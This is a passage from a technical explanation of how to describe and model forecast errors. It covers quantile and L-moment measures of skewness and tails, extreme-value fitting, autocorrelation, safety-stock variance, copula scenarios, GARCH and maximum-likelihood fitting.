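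For the temperature errors, the lower quartile is −3, the median −1.5 and the upper quartile 2, taking each quartile as the median of its half of the data. The upper quartile is 3.5 above the median and the lower quartile is 1.5 below it, so the quartile skewness is (3.5 − 1.5)/5 = 0.4. The conventional skewness of 0.02 does not reflect this asymmetry. For forecast A, the quantile-based measure is 0.26 at the quartiles but 0.56 at the 5% and 95% quantiles, because most of the asymmetry is in the upper tail.

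Tails need a comparison of outer and inner quantiles. A common choice, from Crow and Siddiqui, is

$$T=\frac{Q_{0.975}-Q_{0.025}}{Q_{0.75}-Q_{0.25}} .$$

The ratio of the width of the central 95% of errors to their interquartile range is 2.91 for a normal distribution of any spread and 3.54 for Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom. *Inference for Quantile Measures of Kurtosis, Peakedness and Tail-weight* (2014) notes that such ratios exist for every distribution, while kurtosis does not, and gives confidence intervals for them.

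Users concerned only about shortages can measure the upper tail alone by dividing $Q_{0.975}-Q_{0.5}$ by $Q_{0.75}-Q_{0.5}$. A normal distribution again gives 2.91. Forecast A gives 4.3 for the upper tail and 1.6 for the lower tail, while forecast B gives 1.6 and 4.3.

The drawback of this stability is that quantile measures ignore the size of errors beyond the outermost quantile. The quartile skewness of the S&P 500 returns is 0.08 with or without the 1987 crash, so an investor should not rely on it to judge the risk of a crash. The outer quantile should be as close to the one the decision depends on as the number of errors permits.

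### L-moments

L-moments are a compromise between quantiles and powers. Hosking, in *Some theoretical results concerning L-moments*, defines them using the expected values of the sorted values in small samples. The first, $\lambda_1$, is the mean. The second measures spread and is half the average difference between the larger and smaller of two errors drawn at random.

For the third, draw three errors and sort them as $X_1\le X_2\le X_3$. If the gap between the upper two is usually wider than the gap between the lower two, the distribution leans towards large positive errors. With four errors, the distance between the outermost pair can be compared with three times the distance between the middle pair. In symbols,

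$$\lambda_3=\tfrac13\,\mathbb{E}\big[(X_3-X_2)-(X_2-X_1)\big],\qquad
\lambda_4=\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}\big[(X_4-X_1)-3(X_3-X_2)\big].$$

Dividing the third and fourth L-moments by the second, $\lambda_2$, gives the *L-skewness* and the *L-kurtosis*, which always lie between −1 and 1. They are 0 and 0.123 for a normal distribution, and 0 and 0.194 for Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom. For the errors of forecast A, they are 0.33 and 0.17.

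Nobody has to draw random subsets to calculate them. Sort the $n$ errors as $e_{(1)}\le\dots\le e_{(n)}$ and compute four weighted averages. The first, $b_0$, is the mean, and the others are

$$b_r=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(i-1)(i-2)\cdots(i-r)}{(n-1)(n-2)\cdots(n-r)}\,e_{(i)} ,\qquad r=1,2,3.$$

Then $\lambda_2=2b_1-b_0$, $\lambda_3=6b_2-6b_1+b_0$ and $\lambda_4=20b_3-30b_2+12b_1-b_0$. The temperature errors have $b_0=-0.8$, $b_1=0.567$ and $b_2=0.706$, which gives $\lambda_2=1.93$, $\lambda_3=0.03$ and an L-skewness of 0.02.

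L-moments use each error in proportion to its size, not its third or fourth power, so large errors influence them less than they influence conventional skewness and kurtosis. L-moments also exist whenever the mean does. In Bastianin's samples of 50 from Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom, the average L-kurtosis was within 0.003 of the true value. Outliers can still distort L-moments. When he placed one extreme value, about 33 standard deviations below the mean, among 50 normally distributed ones, the average L-skewness changed from 0 to −0.52, while the quartile skewness barely changed. *Variable screening based on Gaussian Centered L-moments* (2019) also ranks Bowley's quartile skewness as the most robust, followed by L-skewness and then conventional skewness.

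### Reading a Q-Q plot

A *quantile-quantile plot*, or Q-Q plot, shows where a distribution departs from the normal, which a single number cannot do. Each error is a point on the plot, with its value on the vertical axis. The $j$-th smallest of $n$ errors is given the probability $j/(n+1)$, and the standard normal quantile at that probability is its position on the horizontal axis. With 100 errors, the largest has a probability of 100/101 and a horizontal position of 2.33.

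Normal errors lie close to a straight line whose slope is their standard deviation and whose height at zero is their mean. Drawing the line through the two quartiles prevents outliers from tilting it. The departures have typical shapes:

- With heavy tails, the points fall below the line on the left and rise above it on the right.
- With light tails, they do the opposite.
- With positive skewness, they rise above the line at both ends, and with negative skewness they fall below it at both ends.
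- A lone point far from an otherwise straight line, such as the error of 8, suggests a rare event or a mistake in the data.

The outermost points scatter widely even when the normal distribution is correct, so the plot needs an uncertainty band. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) describes how to simulate one by drawing many samples of the same size as the original from the fitted distribution, refitting the distribution to each, and recording how much the quantiles vary at each plotting position. The method works for any reference distribution.

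### How many errors inform a 99% quantile

A user who wants the 99% quantile and has 300 errors can expect only about three of them to lie above it. If the errors are independent, the number $K$ above the true quantile has a binomial distribution with 300 trials and a probability of 0.01. The quantile lies between the eighth-largest and the largest error if $K$ is between 1 and 7, which has a probability of 94% for any continuous distribution. For normal errors, the true quantile is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and this interval would typically extend from about 1.9 to 2.8.

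There is a 4.9% chance that all 300 errors are below the true 99% quantile. A 95% interval for this quantile, with at most a 2.5% risk of missing on each side, therefore requires at least 368 errors, the smallest $n$ for which $0.99^{n}$ is below 0.025. The 95% quantile is easier to estimate because about 15 of the 300 errors exceed it.

Real forecast errors are often correlated over time, and 300 correlated errors contain less information than these figures imply. A single storm might cause the three largest hourly errors. The block bootstrap can account for this correlation because it resamples whole stretches of the record.

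### The Hill estimator

To describe the tail beyond the few largest errors, an analyst has to assume something about its shape. One common assumption is a power law, in which the probability of an error above $x$ falls roughly as $x^{-a}$ for large $x$, where $a$ is the *tail index*. If $a=3$, errors above 20 are about one eighth as frequent as errors above 10. For Student's t, the tail index equals the degrees of freedom, so its kurtosis is not finite when $a$ is 4 or less.

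Under a power law, the logarithm of an error divided by a threshold that it exceeds has an exponential distribution with mean $1/a$. Hill's estimator averages these logarithms over the $k$ largest errors, using the next-largest as the threshold:

$$\frac{1}{\hat a}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{x_{(i)}}{x_{(k+1)}} ,$$

where $x_{(1)}$ is the largest error. If the five largest are 4, 3, 2.6, 2.3 and 2.1 and the sixth is 2, the average is 0.31 and the estimated tail index is about 3.2. The standard error of $1/\hat a$ is roughly $1/(\hat a\sqrt k)$, here 0.14, so five errors cannot distinguish a tail index of 2 from one of 6.

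A larger $k$ reduces this noise but brings in errors from the middle of the distribution, where the power law fails. Analysts usually plot the estimate against $k$ and look for a level stretch, which Belzile and Davison describe as notoriously difficult. Shifting every error by a constant, for example to remove a bias, also changes the estimate.

The estimator also assumes a heavy tail, so it cannot test for one. For normal errors more than two standard deviations above the mean, the average logarithm is about 0.16, which would suggest a tail index of about 6 even though normal tails are not heavy. For this reason, *Asymptotic Properties of the Partition Function and Applications in Tail Index Inference* (2013) warns against using Hill plots to establish that data have heavy tails.

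### Fitting the tail above a threshold

The *generalised Pareto distribution* doesn't require the tail to be heavy. Choose a high threshold $u$ and consider only the amounts by which errors exceed it. For a wide range of distributions, if $u$ is high enough,

$$P(e-u>x\mid e>u)\approx\left(1+\frac{\xi x}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\beta$ depends on the threshold. The shape $\xi$ describes the tail: a positive value means a power law with tail index $1/\xi$, zero means an exponential tail, and a negative value means that errors have an upper limit. If $n_u$ of the $n$ errors exceed $u$, the quantile at probability $p$ is

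$$q_p=u+\frac{\beta}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{n_u}{n(1-p)}\right)^{\xi}-1\right].$$

Suppose 30 of 300 errors exceed a threshold of 1.3 and the fit gives $\beta=0.6$ and $\xi=0.1$. With $n_u=30$ exceedances, the standard error of $\xi$ is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{n_u}=0.2$. The table shows the effect of changing $\xi$ by one standard error while keeping $\beta$ fixed.

| Shape $\xi$ | 99% quantile | 99.9% quantile |
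|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 7.3 |

The 99% quantile is reasonably stable because a few observed errors lie beyond it. The 99.9% quantile is an extrapolation and depends heavily on the shape parameter $\xi$. In a real fit, a higher $\xi$ usually comes with a lower scale parameter $\beta$, which offsets part of the effect on the quantile.

Choosing the threshold involves the same trade-off as choosing $k$ in Hill's estimator, since the formula may not hold if the threshold is too low and few errors remain if it is too high. Belzile and Davison suggest a minimum of about 20 exceedances. One check is to plot the average excess over each candidate threshold, which should be roughly a straight line with slope $\xi/(1-\xi)$ above a suitable threshold. Another is to see whether the estimated shape stays constant as the threshold rises.

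There are more formal rules for choosing the threshold, but Belzile and Davison reviewed over 40 of them and found none that was clearly best. In their simulations, the threshold that gave the best estimate of the 99.9% quantile usually lay between the 87% and 90% quantiles. They also applied many of the rules to 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua. The rules based on the generalised Pareto distribution gave thresholds from 14 to 53 millimetres, leaving between 663 and 34 exceedances, but their estimates of the daily rainfall expected once in a hundred years still ranged only from 108 to 125 millimetres. Rules based mostly on Hill's estimator gave estimates from 48 to 348 millimetres.

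Runs of large errors need separate treatment here too, because ignoring autocorrelation can seriously bias the estimated extremes. A traditional remedy is to keep only the largest error in each cluster. Murphy, Tawn and Varty (2023), in *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes*, add that an interval based on a single threshold is an inaccurate measure of uncertainty because it treats the threshold as known. They therefore include uncertainty about the threshold when estimating the uncertainty of the quantile.

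## How do errors depend on each other and on conditions?

Most formulas for quantiles and their standard errors treat forecast errors as independent draws from one distribution. Recorded errors often violate both assumptions, because large errors tend to follow other large errors and some days are harder to forecast than others.

### Correlation across time and across leads

Suppose a weather service issues a forecast every day for each of the next 24 hours. Its errors form a table with one row per day of issue and one column per lead. Reading down a column gives a time series, such as all the errors made 12 hours ahead. The *autocorrelation* of this series at lag $k$ is the correlation between errors $k$ periods apart:

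$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{t=k+1}^{n}(e_t-\bar e)(e_{t-k}-\bar e)}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(e_t-\bar e)^2}.$$

Of the two short runs of electricity errors above, the run +1, +1, −1, −1 has $r_1 = 0.25$, and the run with alternating signs has $r_1 = -0.75$.

Each row contains the errors of a single forecast at successive leads. If a forecast that is too low for noon is usually also too low for one o'clock, those two columns are positively correlated. In the weather forecasts that Danner and de Meer examined, the correlation between neighbouring hourly leads was 0.58, and it weakened as the leads got further apart. Someone scheduling a battery for tomorrow needs these correlations between leads. To find out whether yesterday's error could improve today's forecast, a forecaster needs the correlations between successive errors in the same column.

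Independent errors also have sample autocorrelations that differ from zero by chance, typically by about $1/\sqrt n$. The *Ljung-Box test* checks whether the first $m$ of them are jointly larger than chance would produce. It calculates

$$Q=n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{r_k^2}{n-k}$$

and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom. With 100 errors and autocorrelations of 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0 at the first four lags, $Q$ is 10.6. Independent errors would exceed 9.49 only 5% of the time, so the test rejects independence. Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña (2026), in *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and non-normal forecast errors*, found significant autocorrelation with this test in 58% of the 153 products of a consumer goods company.

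A statistically significant result may not matter in practice. With 10,000 hourly errors, an autocorrelation of 0.04 at the first lag and zero at all others is highly significant, but it makes the variance of a sum of many consecutive errors only about 8% higher than if the errors were uncorrelated.

### Why good forecasts have correlated errors

Autocorrelation in one-step errors means that the forecaster has not used all the available information, because the last error helps to predict the next. At longer leads, even the best possible forecasts have autocorrelated errors. Suppose a price changes each day by an unpredictable shock, and the shocks are independent with equal variance. The best forecast at any lead is today's price, and the error four days ahead is the sum of the next four shocks. The error of the four-day forecast issued a day later is also the sum of four shocks, three of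 which are the same, so the correlation between the two errors is 0.75. The correlation falls to 0.5 for forecasts issued two days apart, 0.25 for three days and zero for four.

A Ljung-Box test on four-day-ahead errors would reject independence even for a forecast that nobody could improve. Testing the one-step errors avoids this problem.

Errors in forecasts of the same hour at different lead times overlap in the same way. *A Conditional Model of Wind Power Forecast Errors* (2017) points out that forecasts issued 24, 6 and 4 hours ahead have correlated errors. If the price moved by one random shock each hour, the 24-hour error would contain all six shocks of the 6-hour error, which gives a correlation of $6/\sqrt{24\times 6}=0.5$. A grid operator who buys reserve the day before and adjusts it six hours ahead has to account for the correlation between the two forecasts' errors.

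### The variance of a sum

A buffer that has to last several periods must cover the sum of their errors. Squaring the sum produces each error's square and, for every pair, twice their product, so

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{L}e_i\Big)=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\operatorname{Var}(e_i)+2\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{Cov}(e_i,e_j).$$

If every error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the correlation $\rho_k$ depends only on the distance $k$ between two errors, there are $L-k$ pairs at each distance and

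$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{L}e_i\Big)=\sigma^2\Big[L+2\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}(L-k)\rho_k\Big].$$

If errors are uncorrelated across periods, their sum over $L$ periods has variance $L\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt L\,\sigma$. Under this square-root-of-time rule, four periods need twice the buffer of one.

Now let the correlation fall as $0.58^k$, starting from the value in the weather data. For four steps, the bracket is

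$$4+2(3\times0.58+2\times0.336+0.195)=9.22,$$

so the standard deviation is 3.04 times the single-step value. A user who follows the square-root rule and holds a 95% buffer for normal errors would run short 14% of the time. Other patterns of correlation give very different results.

| Correlation at distance $k$ | Standard deviation over 4 steps | Over 24 steps |
|---|---|---|
| $(-0.3)^k$ | 1.58 | 3.64 |
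| 0 | 2.00 | 4.90 |
| $0.58^k$ | 3.04 | 9.15 |
| 0.58 at every distance | 3.31 | 18.55 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 24.00 |

When the correlation between errors fades over time, the standard deviation of their sum eventually grows with the square root of time again, but remains larger than it would be for independent errors. If the correlation at lag $k$ is $0.58^k$, the standard deviation approaches 1.94 times the value given by the square-root rule. When the correlation does not fade, the standard deviation grows almost in proportion to time, so a weak but permanent correlation can matter more over a long period than a strong but brief one.

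A simple check on past data is to divide the variance of the $L$-step sums by $L$ times the variance of the single errors. The ratio is close to 1 if the square-root rule holds. In the four-step example, it is 2.3.

### Correlation from the forecast itself

Forecast errors at different leads can be correlated even when the outcomes are completely independent. Prak, Teunter and Syntetos (2017), in *On the Calculation of Safety Stocks when Demand is Forecasted*, show this for demand that varies independently around a constant mean $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The forecaster estimates $\mu$ from past sales and uses the estimate $\hat Y$ for every future period. The error in any period is then

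$$e=(Y-\mu)+(\mu-\hat Y).$$

The first bracket is new in each period, but the second is the same throughout. If $\hat Y$ happens to be two units too low, every forecast in the replenishment time is two units too low. Over $L$ periods the shared part adds up to $L(\mu-\hat Y)$, so the variance of the total error is

$$L\sigma^2+L^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat Y).$$

Many textbooks and software packages multiply the variance of single-period errors by $L$, which gives $L\sigma^2+L\operatorname{Var}(\hat Y)$. Others multiply the variance of demand by $L$ and leave out the forecast's uncertainty. *On the calculation of safety stocks* (Syntetos and Teunter) shows that adding up single-period error variances always gives too low a figure when demand is stationary.

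If $\hat Y$ is the average of the last $M$ periods, its variance is $\sigma^2/M$. If demand is normal and replenishment takes four periods, the safety stock then has to rise by the following amounts.

| Periods averaged | Increase over the rule based on single-period errors | Increase over the rule based on demand variance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26% | 41% |
| 12 | 11% | 15% |
| 52 | 3% | 4% |

A required increase of 41% means the usual formula sets the stock 29% too low. Prak and colleagues summarise their results as safety stocks up to 30% too low, although their tables include larger gaps for forecasts based on very few observations. In their simulations with a 95% target and an eight-period average, the rule based on single-period errors prevented a shortage in only 92% of replenishment cycles.

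These figures assume independent demand with a constant mean, a fixed replenishment time, an unbiased forecast and a known $\sigma$. When the seller has to estimate $\sigma$ from the same $M$ periods, Prak and colleagues replace the normal quantile with one from Student's t distribution with $M-1$ degrees of freedom. For $M=12$, this raises the 95% multiplier from 1.645 to 1.796.

A Ljung-Box test on the one-step errors would not detect this problem. With $M=12$, the errors at any two leads of the same forecast have a correlation of $1/(M+1)=0.077$. Successive one-step errors have an autocorrelation of only about −0.006, because the forecaster updates the average every period. Both numbers follow from the same model of demand, but the safety stock depends on the correlation between leads.

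### Adding up errors over the decision's own window

Planners can avoid estimating all these correlations by recording the sum of the errors over the periods that a decision affects, using the forecasts available at the time of the decision. At the consumer goods company, the production plan is fixed for four weeks, so a decision in week $t$ affects weeks $t+4$ to $t+7$. For every past week, Fernández-Palacios and colleagues therefore add up the errors of the forecasts issued that week for those four later weeks. The distribution of the sums reflects the correlation between weeks, any bias and the lower accuracy of forecasts at longer leads.

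Prak and colleagues consider forecasting demand over the whole replenishment time as if it were one period. They note that each product would then need its own forecasting period, and that the method does not work when replenishment times are random.

Four-week error sums that start in consecutive weeks share three weeks of demand, so they are not independent. Four years of records contain about 200 sums, but only about 50 that do not overlap. If the weekly errors are independent and normal, the 200 overlapping sums estimate the variance about as precisely as 73 independent ones. Using all the sums is therefore better than using every fourth one, but confidence intervals calculated as if all 200 were independent would be too narrow.

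The *block bootstrap* provides better intervals. An ordinary bootstrap draws single values from the record at random, with replacement, which destroys their order. The block version draws stretches of consecutive values. With 200 sums and blocks of 12, it works as follows:

1. List the 189 possible blocks of 12 consecutive sums.
2. Draw 17 blocks at random, with replacement, join them and cut the result to 200 values.
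3. Calculate the quantity of interest, such as the 95% quantile.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Short blocks break up too much of the dependence and make the interval too narrow. Very long blocks leave so few different combinations that the interval becomes erratic. For overlapping sums, a block should be several times as long as the overlap. The method cannot produce an error larger than the largest on record, so it helps little with extreme quantiles.

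### From separate distributions to scenarios

A battery operator needs whole paths of possible errors, not just their sum. If the errors are normal, a *covariance matrix* describes them completely. Its diagonal holds the variance at each lead, and its other entries hold the covariance of each pair of leads. For 24 leads, there are 24 variances and 276 different covariances. A computer can then use the matrix to draw as many paths, called scenarios, as the optimisation needs.

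Errors that are skewed or heavy-tailed require one more step. A *copula* is a function that describes how several variables depend on each other, separately from the distribution of each one. By Sklar's theorem, any joint distribution $F$ can be written as

$$F(z_1,\dots,z_d)=C\big(F_1(z_1),\dots,F_d(z_d)\big),$$

where $F_i$ is the distribution at lead $i$ and $C$ is the copula. The *Gaussian copula* borrows its dependence from a multivariate normal distribution and leaves each $F_i$ free to have any shape.

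Pinson, Papaefthymiou and colleagues (2009), in *From probabilistic forecasts to statistical scenarios of short-term wind power production*, built such scenarios for a 21-megawatt wind farm in Denmark, using hourly forecasts up to 43 hours ahead. For each past forecast and lead, they calculated the probability that the forecast distribution gave to outcomes at or below the actual one. If the distributions are reliable, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the inverse of the standard normal distribution function turns them into standard normal values. The correlations of the transformed values across leads form the matrix $\Sigma$.

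Reversing the procedure creates a scenario. It draws correlated normal values using $\Sigma$, converts each into a probability and looks up the corresponding quantile of the new forecast distribution at that lead time. Suppose the errors at two neighbouring hours both follow the skewed distribution of forecast A, and the normal values have a correlation of 0.58. A draw of 1.50 and 1.03 gives probabilities of 93% and 85%, which correspond to errors of 1.71 and 0.89. Both outcomes are well above the forecast, as on a day when the forecast misses a weather front.

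Dependence between leads can change with the seasons, so Pinson and colleagues update the matrix with every new forecast and gradually reduce the influence of old ones. The matrix also grows quickly as sites are added. *Weather-Informed Probabilistic Forecasting and Scenario Generation in Power Systems* (2024) extends the method to many sites at once over 48 hours. Its data include 286 wind generators in the central United States, and a matrix for all of them would contain about 94 million different correlations. When the record is short, assuming a simple pattern is safer. *Multi-Period Flexibility Forecast for Low Voltage Prosumers* (2017) assumes that the correlation between leads of a solar forecast decays exponentially with the time between them, which leaves one parameter to estimate.

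A known weakness of the Gaussian copula is that the dependence between errors fades as they become more extreme. With a correlation of 0.58, if the error at one lead exceeds its 99% quantile, the error at the next lead exceeds its own 99% quantile about 17% of the time. At the 99.9% quantile this probability is about 9%, and it falls towards zero at higher quantiles. With a Student's t copula with 4 degrees of freedom and the same correlation, it approaches 30% instead. If storms cause extreme errors at many leads together, scenarios from the Gaussian copula will contain too few of these joint extremes.

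*An Unsupervised Deep Learning Approach for Scenario Forecasts* (2017) offers some evidence that the difference can be detected in practice. A neural network trained to separate generated wind series from measured ones could still distinguish series generated by a Gaussian copula. This result does not show how much worse a decision based on the copula series would be, and the network came from a rival method for generating scenarios. Scores for whole paths, discussed later, give a fairer comparison.

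### Errors as the sum of later revisions

Another way to generate paths is to model how forecasts change. A forecast of Friday's demand issued on Monday usually changes on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, until the actual figure replaces it. The error of Monday's forecast is the sum of these changes, including the last one, from the final forecast to the actual figure. In the *martingale model of forecast evolution*, nobody can predict the changes from what is already known, so they average zero. Inventory researchers have used the model since the 1990s, and *Safety stock placement in supply chains with demand forecast updates* applies it to decide where in a supply chain to hold stock.

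In *Energy system device sizing under closed-loop operation with imperfect forecasts*, Koepele, Wallington and colleagues (2026) use the model to study a building with solar panels, a battery, a heat pump and a heat store. At each two-hour step, the model revises all the forecasts for the next 24 hours. Each revision has variance $\sigma^2$, and revisions made at the same time to forecasts $k$ steps apart have correlation $\rho^k$. Revisions made at different times are independent.

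The properties of the errors follow from these assumptions. A forecast $h$ steps ahead still has $h$ revisions to come, so its error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt h\,\sigma$. Two errors of the same forecast, at leads $h$ and $h+k$, share $h$ moments of revision, which gives them a correlation of

$$\rho^{k}\sqrt{\frac{h}{h+k}} .$$

With the study's main value of $\rho=0.78$, the correlation is 0.55 between the first and second steps and 0.75 between the eleventh and twelfth. Successive forecasts are also consistent with each other, which matters because the building's controller makes a new plan at every step. Drawing a new path from a copula for every forecast would not ensure this consistency.

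With $\sigma=0.10$, a design based on perfect foresight cost 14.7% more to operate than planned. Choosing device sizes to account for imperfect forecasts reduced this excess to 13.1%. As $\sigma$ increased, the best design had a smaller battery and more solar panels and heat storage, and from $\sigma=0.14$ it had no battery in most scenarios. The new design generally helped less when revisions were weakly correlated ($\rho=0.37$) than when $\rho$ was 0.78 or more. Longer runs of errors with the same sign disrupt the storage schedule and leave more heat demand unmet.

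Koepele and colleagues did not fit $\sigma$ and $\rho$ to real forecasts. They tested each design on the same errors they had used to choose it, so the savings are an upper limit. They compared correlations using only one simulated year.

The model also implies that errors grow steadily with lead time. If they level off, a process that returns to its average may fit better. *Understanding the role and value of battery storage in renewables-rich distribution grids* (2026) uses such a process to generate solar forecast errors, so a deviation persists for a while and then fades.

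### When the spread changes

Uncorrelated errors can still depend on each other through their size. Suppose that the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 on half of all days and 1.5 on the other half. Pooling them gives a variance of $(0.25+2.25)/2=1.25$. The average fourth power of a normal error is $3\sigma^4$, so the kurtosis of the pooled errors is

$$\frac{3\,(0.5^4+1.5^4)/2}{1.25^2}\approx4.9 .$$

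Taken together, the errors look heavy-tailed, although they are normal on each day. More generally, normal errors whose standard deviation $\sigma$ varies have a kurtosis of $3\,\mathbb{E}\sigma^4/(\mathbb{E}\sigma^2)^2$, which exceeds the normal distribution's value of 3.

A single buffer set from the pooled errors is too large on calm days and too small on volatile ones, however well the pooled distribution is fitted. The pooled 95% quantile is 1.92, while calm days need 0.82 and volatile days need 2.47. Someone who always holds 1.92 runs short on 5% of days overall, as intended, but almost never on calm days and on 10% of volatile days, when the outcome is hardest to predict. If a missing unit costs 19 times as much as a surplus one, the constant buffer costs 28% more than a buffer that changes with the spread of the errors. It is also larger on average, at 1.92 against 1.64.

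This matters only if the user can tell calm days from volatile ones in advance. One source of information is the size of recent errors. A *GARCH* model, short for generalised autoregressive conditional heteroscedasticity, updates the variance after every error:

$$\sigma_t^2=\omega+a\,e_{t-1}^2+b\,\sigma_{t-1}^2 .$$

The long-run variance is $\omega/(1-a-b)$, which equals 1 when $\omega=0.05$, $a=0.15$ and $b=0.80$. An error of 3 on a day when the variance is 1 raises the next day's variance to $0.05+0.15\times9+0.80=2.2$. The standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.48, and the 95% buffer for normal errors from 1.64 to 2.44. Without further large errors, half of the excess variance disappears in about two weeks.

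The errors of such a model have no autocorrelation, but their squares do. Applying the Ljung-Box test to the squared errors can therefore reveal a changing spread that the same test on the raw errors misses. GARCH is less useful for decisions made well in advance. In the same example, the expected standard deviation 28 days ahead is only 1.14, so the recent shock is of little use to a buyer who has to order that early. Standard GARCH also treats positive and negative errors of the same size alike.

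For longer leads, conditions known at the time of the decision are often more informative. One of these is the forecast itself, since a shop is usually less certain about a week in which it expects to sell 400 units than about a week in which it expects 50. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues let the average squared error rise in a straight line with the forecast $F$, so that the scale of the errors is

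$$s=\sqrt{\omega+\beta F}.$$

With $\omega=100$ and $\beta=2$, the scale of the errors is 14 units for a forecast of 50 and 30 units for a forecast of 400. If safety stock always covered the same number of days of forecast sales, it would rise eightfold between these two forecasts, although the errors only roughly double. Tests found a link between the forecast and the spread of the errors in 47% of the company's products, so no single rule would suit them all.

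Bias can also increase squared errors. If a company is consistently too optimistic about promotions, its squared errors will be larger in promotion weeks, and the formula will add stock when the company already has too much. It is better to remove any bias that depends on the forecast before estimating the spread.

The analyst can divide each error by its predicted standard deviation and pool the results. In the example of calm and volatile days, the standardised errors are normal, with a kurtosis of 3. Multiplying their quantiles by the standard deviation predicted for a given day gives the right buffer for that day. This approach assumes that conditions change the scale of the errors but not the shape of their distribution.

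### Errors that change over the years

Forecasting methods, products and markets also change slowly, so past errors may not represent current ones. Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña (2026), in *Beyond recency and magnitude*, examined weekly errors from 2021 to 2024 at a consumer goods company. They calculated that checking a 98% service level to within two percentage points takes 188 replenishment cycles, or three to four years of data. They also tested whether each product's errors in earlier years had the same location and the same overall distribution as in 2024. Only about 15% of products passed both tests for three or more years.

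Both tests assume independent errors. Positive autocorrelation makes them reject too often, so the true share of stable products may be higher.

Forecasts improved for many products, though unevenly. For 61% of products, the median error moved closer to zero and the spread between the quartiles narrowed. About 25% would show both trends if each were equally likely to go either way and the two were unrelated. The evidence for any one product is weak because each has only four annual values.

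The study proposes removing errors that have an unusually strong influence on the overall distribution, whatever their age. In a simulation of 2025, this method met the 98% target with 5% to 23% less stock than four alternatives that used all four years of errors in other ways. But its stock and service did not differ significantly from the results of using only the latest year's errors.

Fernández-Palacios and colleagues still prefer the longer record, because a single year can be unusual. In 2025 a successful promotion that planners had left out of the forecast produced large positive errors for some products. A company that relied on that year alone would hold extra stock in 2026 to cover similar errors, whether or not it repeated the promotion.

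## Which distributions can describe forecast errors, and how are they fitted?

A few hundred past errors show roughly how often moderate errors occur, but the record has gaps and ends at the largest error so far. An analyst can estimate the missing probabilities by assuming that the errors follow a distribution from a particular *family*, a set of distributions that share a formula with a few adjustable parameters. Fitting the family means choosing the parameter values. Removing predictable changes in spread from the errors first, as described above, helps.

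### Maximum likelihood and the normal distribution

The normal distribution has two parameters, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. Its density is

$$f(e)=\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(e-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The *likelihood* of a pair of values is the product of the densities at all the recorded errors. *Maximum likelihood*, which Smyl, Bergmeir and colleagues (2023), in *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models*, call the most popular way to estimate parameters in classical statistics, chooses the values that make this product largest. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

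$$\ell(\mu,\sigma)=-n\ln\sigma-\frac n2\ln 2\pi-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^n(e_i-\mu)^2 .$$

Only the last term contains $\mu$, and it is largest when $\mu$ is the average error. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma$ to zero then gives

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(e_i-\bar e)^2 .$$

The fitted mean is therefore the bias, and the fitted standard deviation equals the RMSE when the bias is zero. For the ten temperature errors, the fitted mean is −0.8 °C and the fitted standard deviation is 3.06 °C, with a log-likelihood of −25.4. If the mean is fixed at zero, the best-fitting standard deviation is the RMSE, 3.16 °C, and the log-likelihood falls only to −25.7. The ten errors are thus little evidence that the forecasts were biased.

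The RMSE thus describes the whole distribution, including every quantile, if the errors are unbiased, normal and identically distributed.

The MAE has the same role for the *Laplace distribution*, which corresponds to absolute error, as *Neural Regression For Scale-Varying Targets* (2022) points out. The Laplace density, $e^{-|e-m|/b}/(2b)$, has a sharp peak and falls exponentially on both sides. Maximum likelihood sets $m$ to the median error and $b$ to the average absolute distance from it. When the median is zero, $b$ equals the MAE, and the distribution's 99% quantile is 3.91 times the MAE.

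### Student's t distribution

Smyl and colleagues object that a normal distribution makes outliers extremely improbable. Under a normal distribution, an error more than five standard deviations from the mean has a probability of about one in 1.7 million, so hourly forecasts would produce one about every 200 years. Under Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, they would produce one about every month.

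With location $m$, scale $s$ and degrees of freedom $\nu$, the density of Student's t is

$$f(e)=\frac{\Gamma\left(\frac{\nu+1}{2}\right)}{\Gamma\left(\frac{\nu}{2}\right)\sqrt{\pi\nu}\,s}\left[1+\frac{(e-m)^2}{\nu s^2}\right]^{-(\nu+1)/2},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The distribution is symmetric around $m$ and approaches the normal as $\nu$ grows. Its variance is $s^2\nu/(\nu-2)$ for $\nu$ above 2, so the scale is smaller than the standard deviation. With $\nu=5$, someone who enters the RMSE as the scale gets a distribution that is 29% too wide.

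Student's t distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom has kurtosis $3+6/(\nu-4)$ for $\nu$ above 4, and far from the centre its density falls as $|e|^{-\nu-1}$, as *Where does the tail start?* (2024) notes. For large $x$, the probability of an error above $x$ therefore falls as $x^{-\nu}$, the power law that Hill's estimator assumes.

Solving the kurtosis formula for $\nu$ gives a quick estimate:

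$$\hat\nu=4+\frac{6}{\text{kurtosis}-3}.$$

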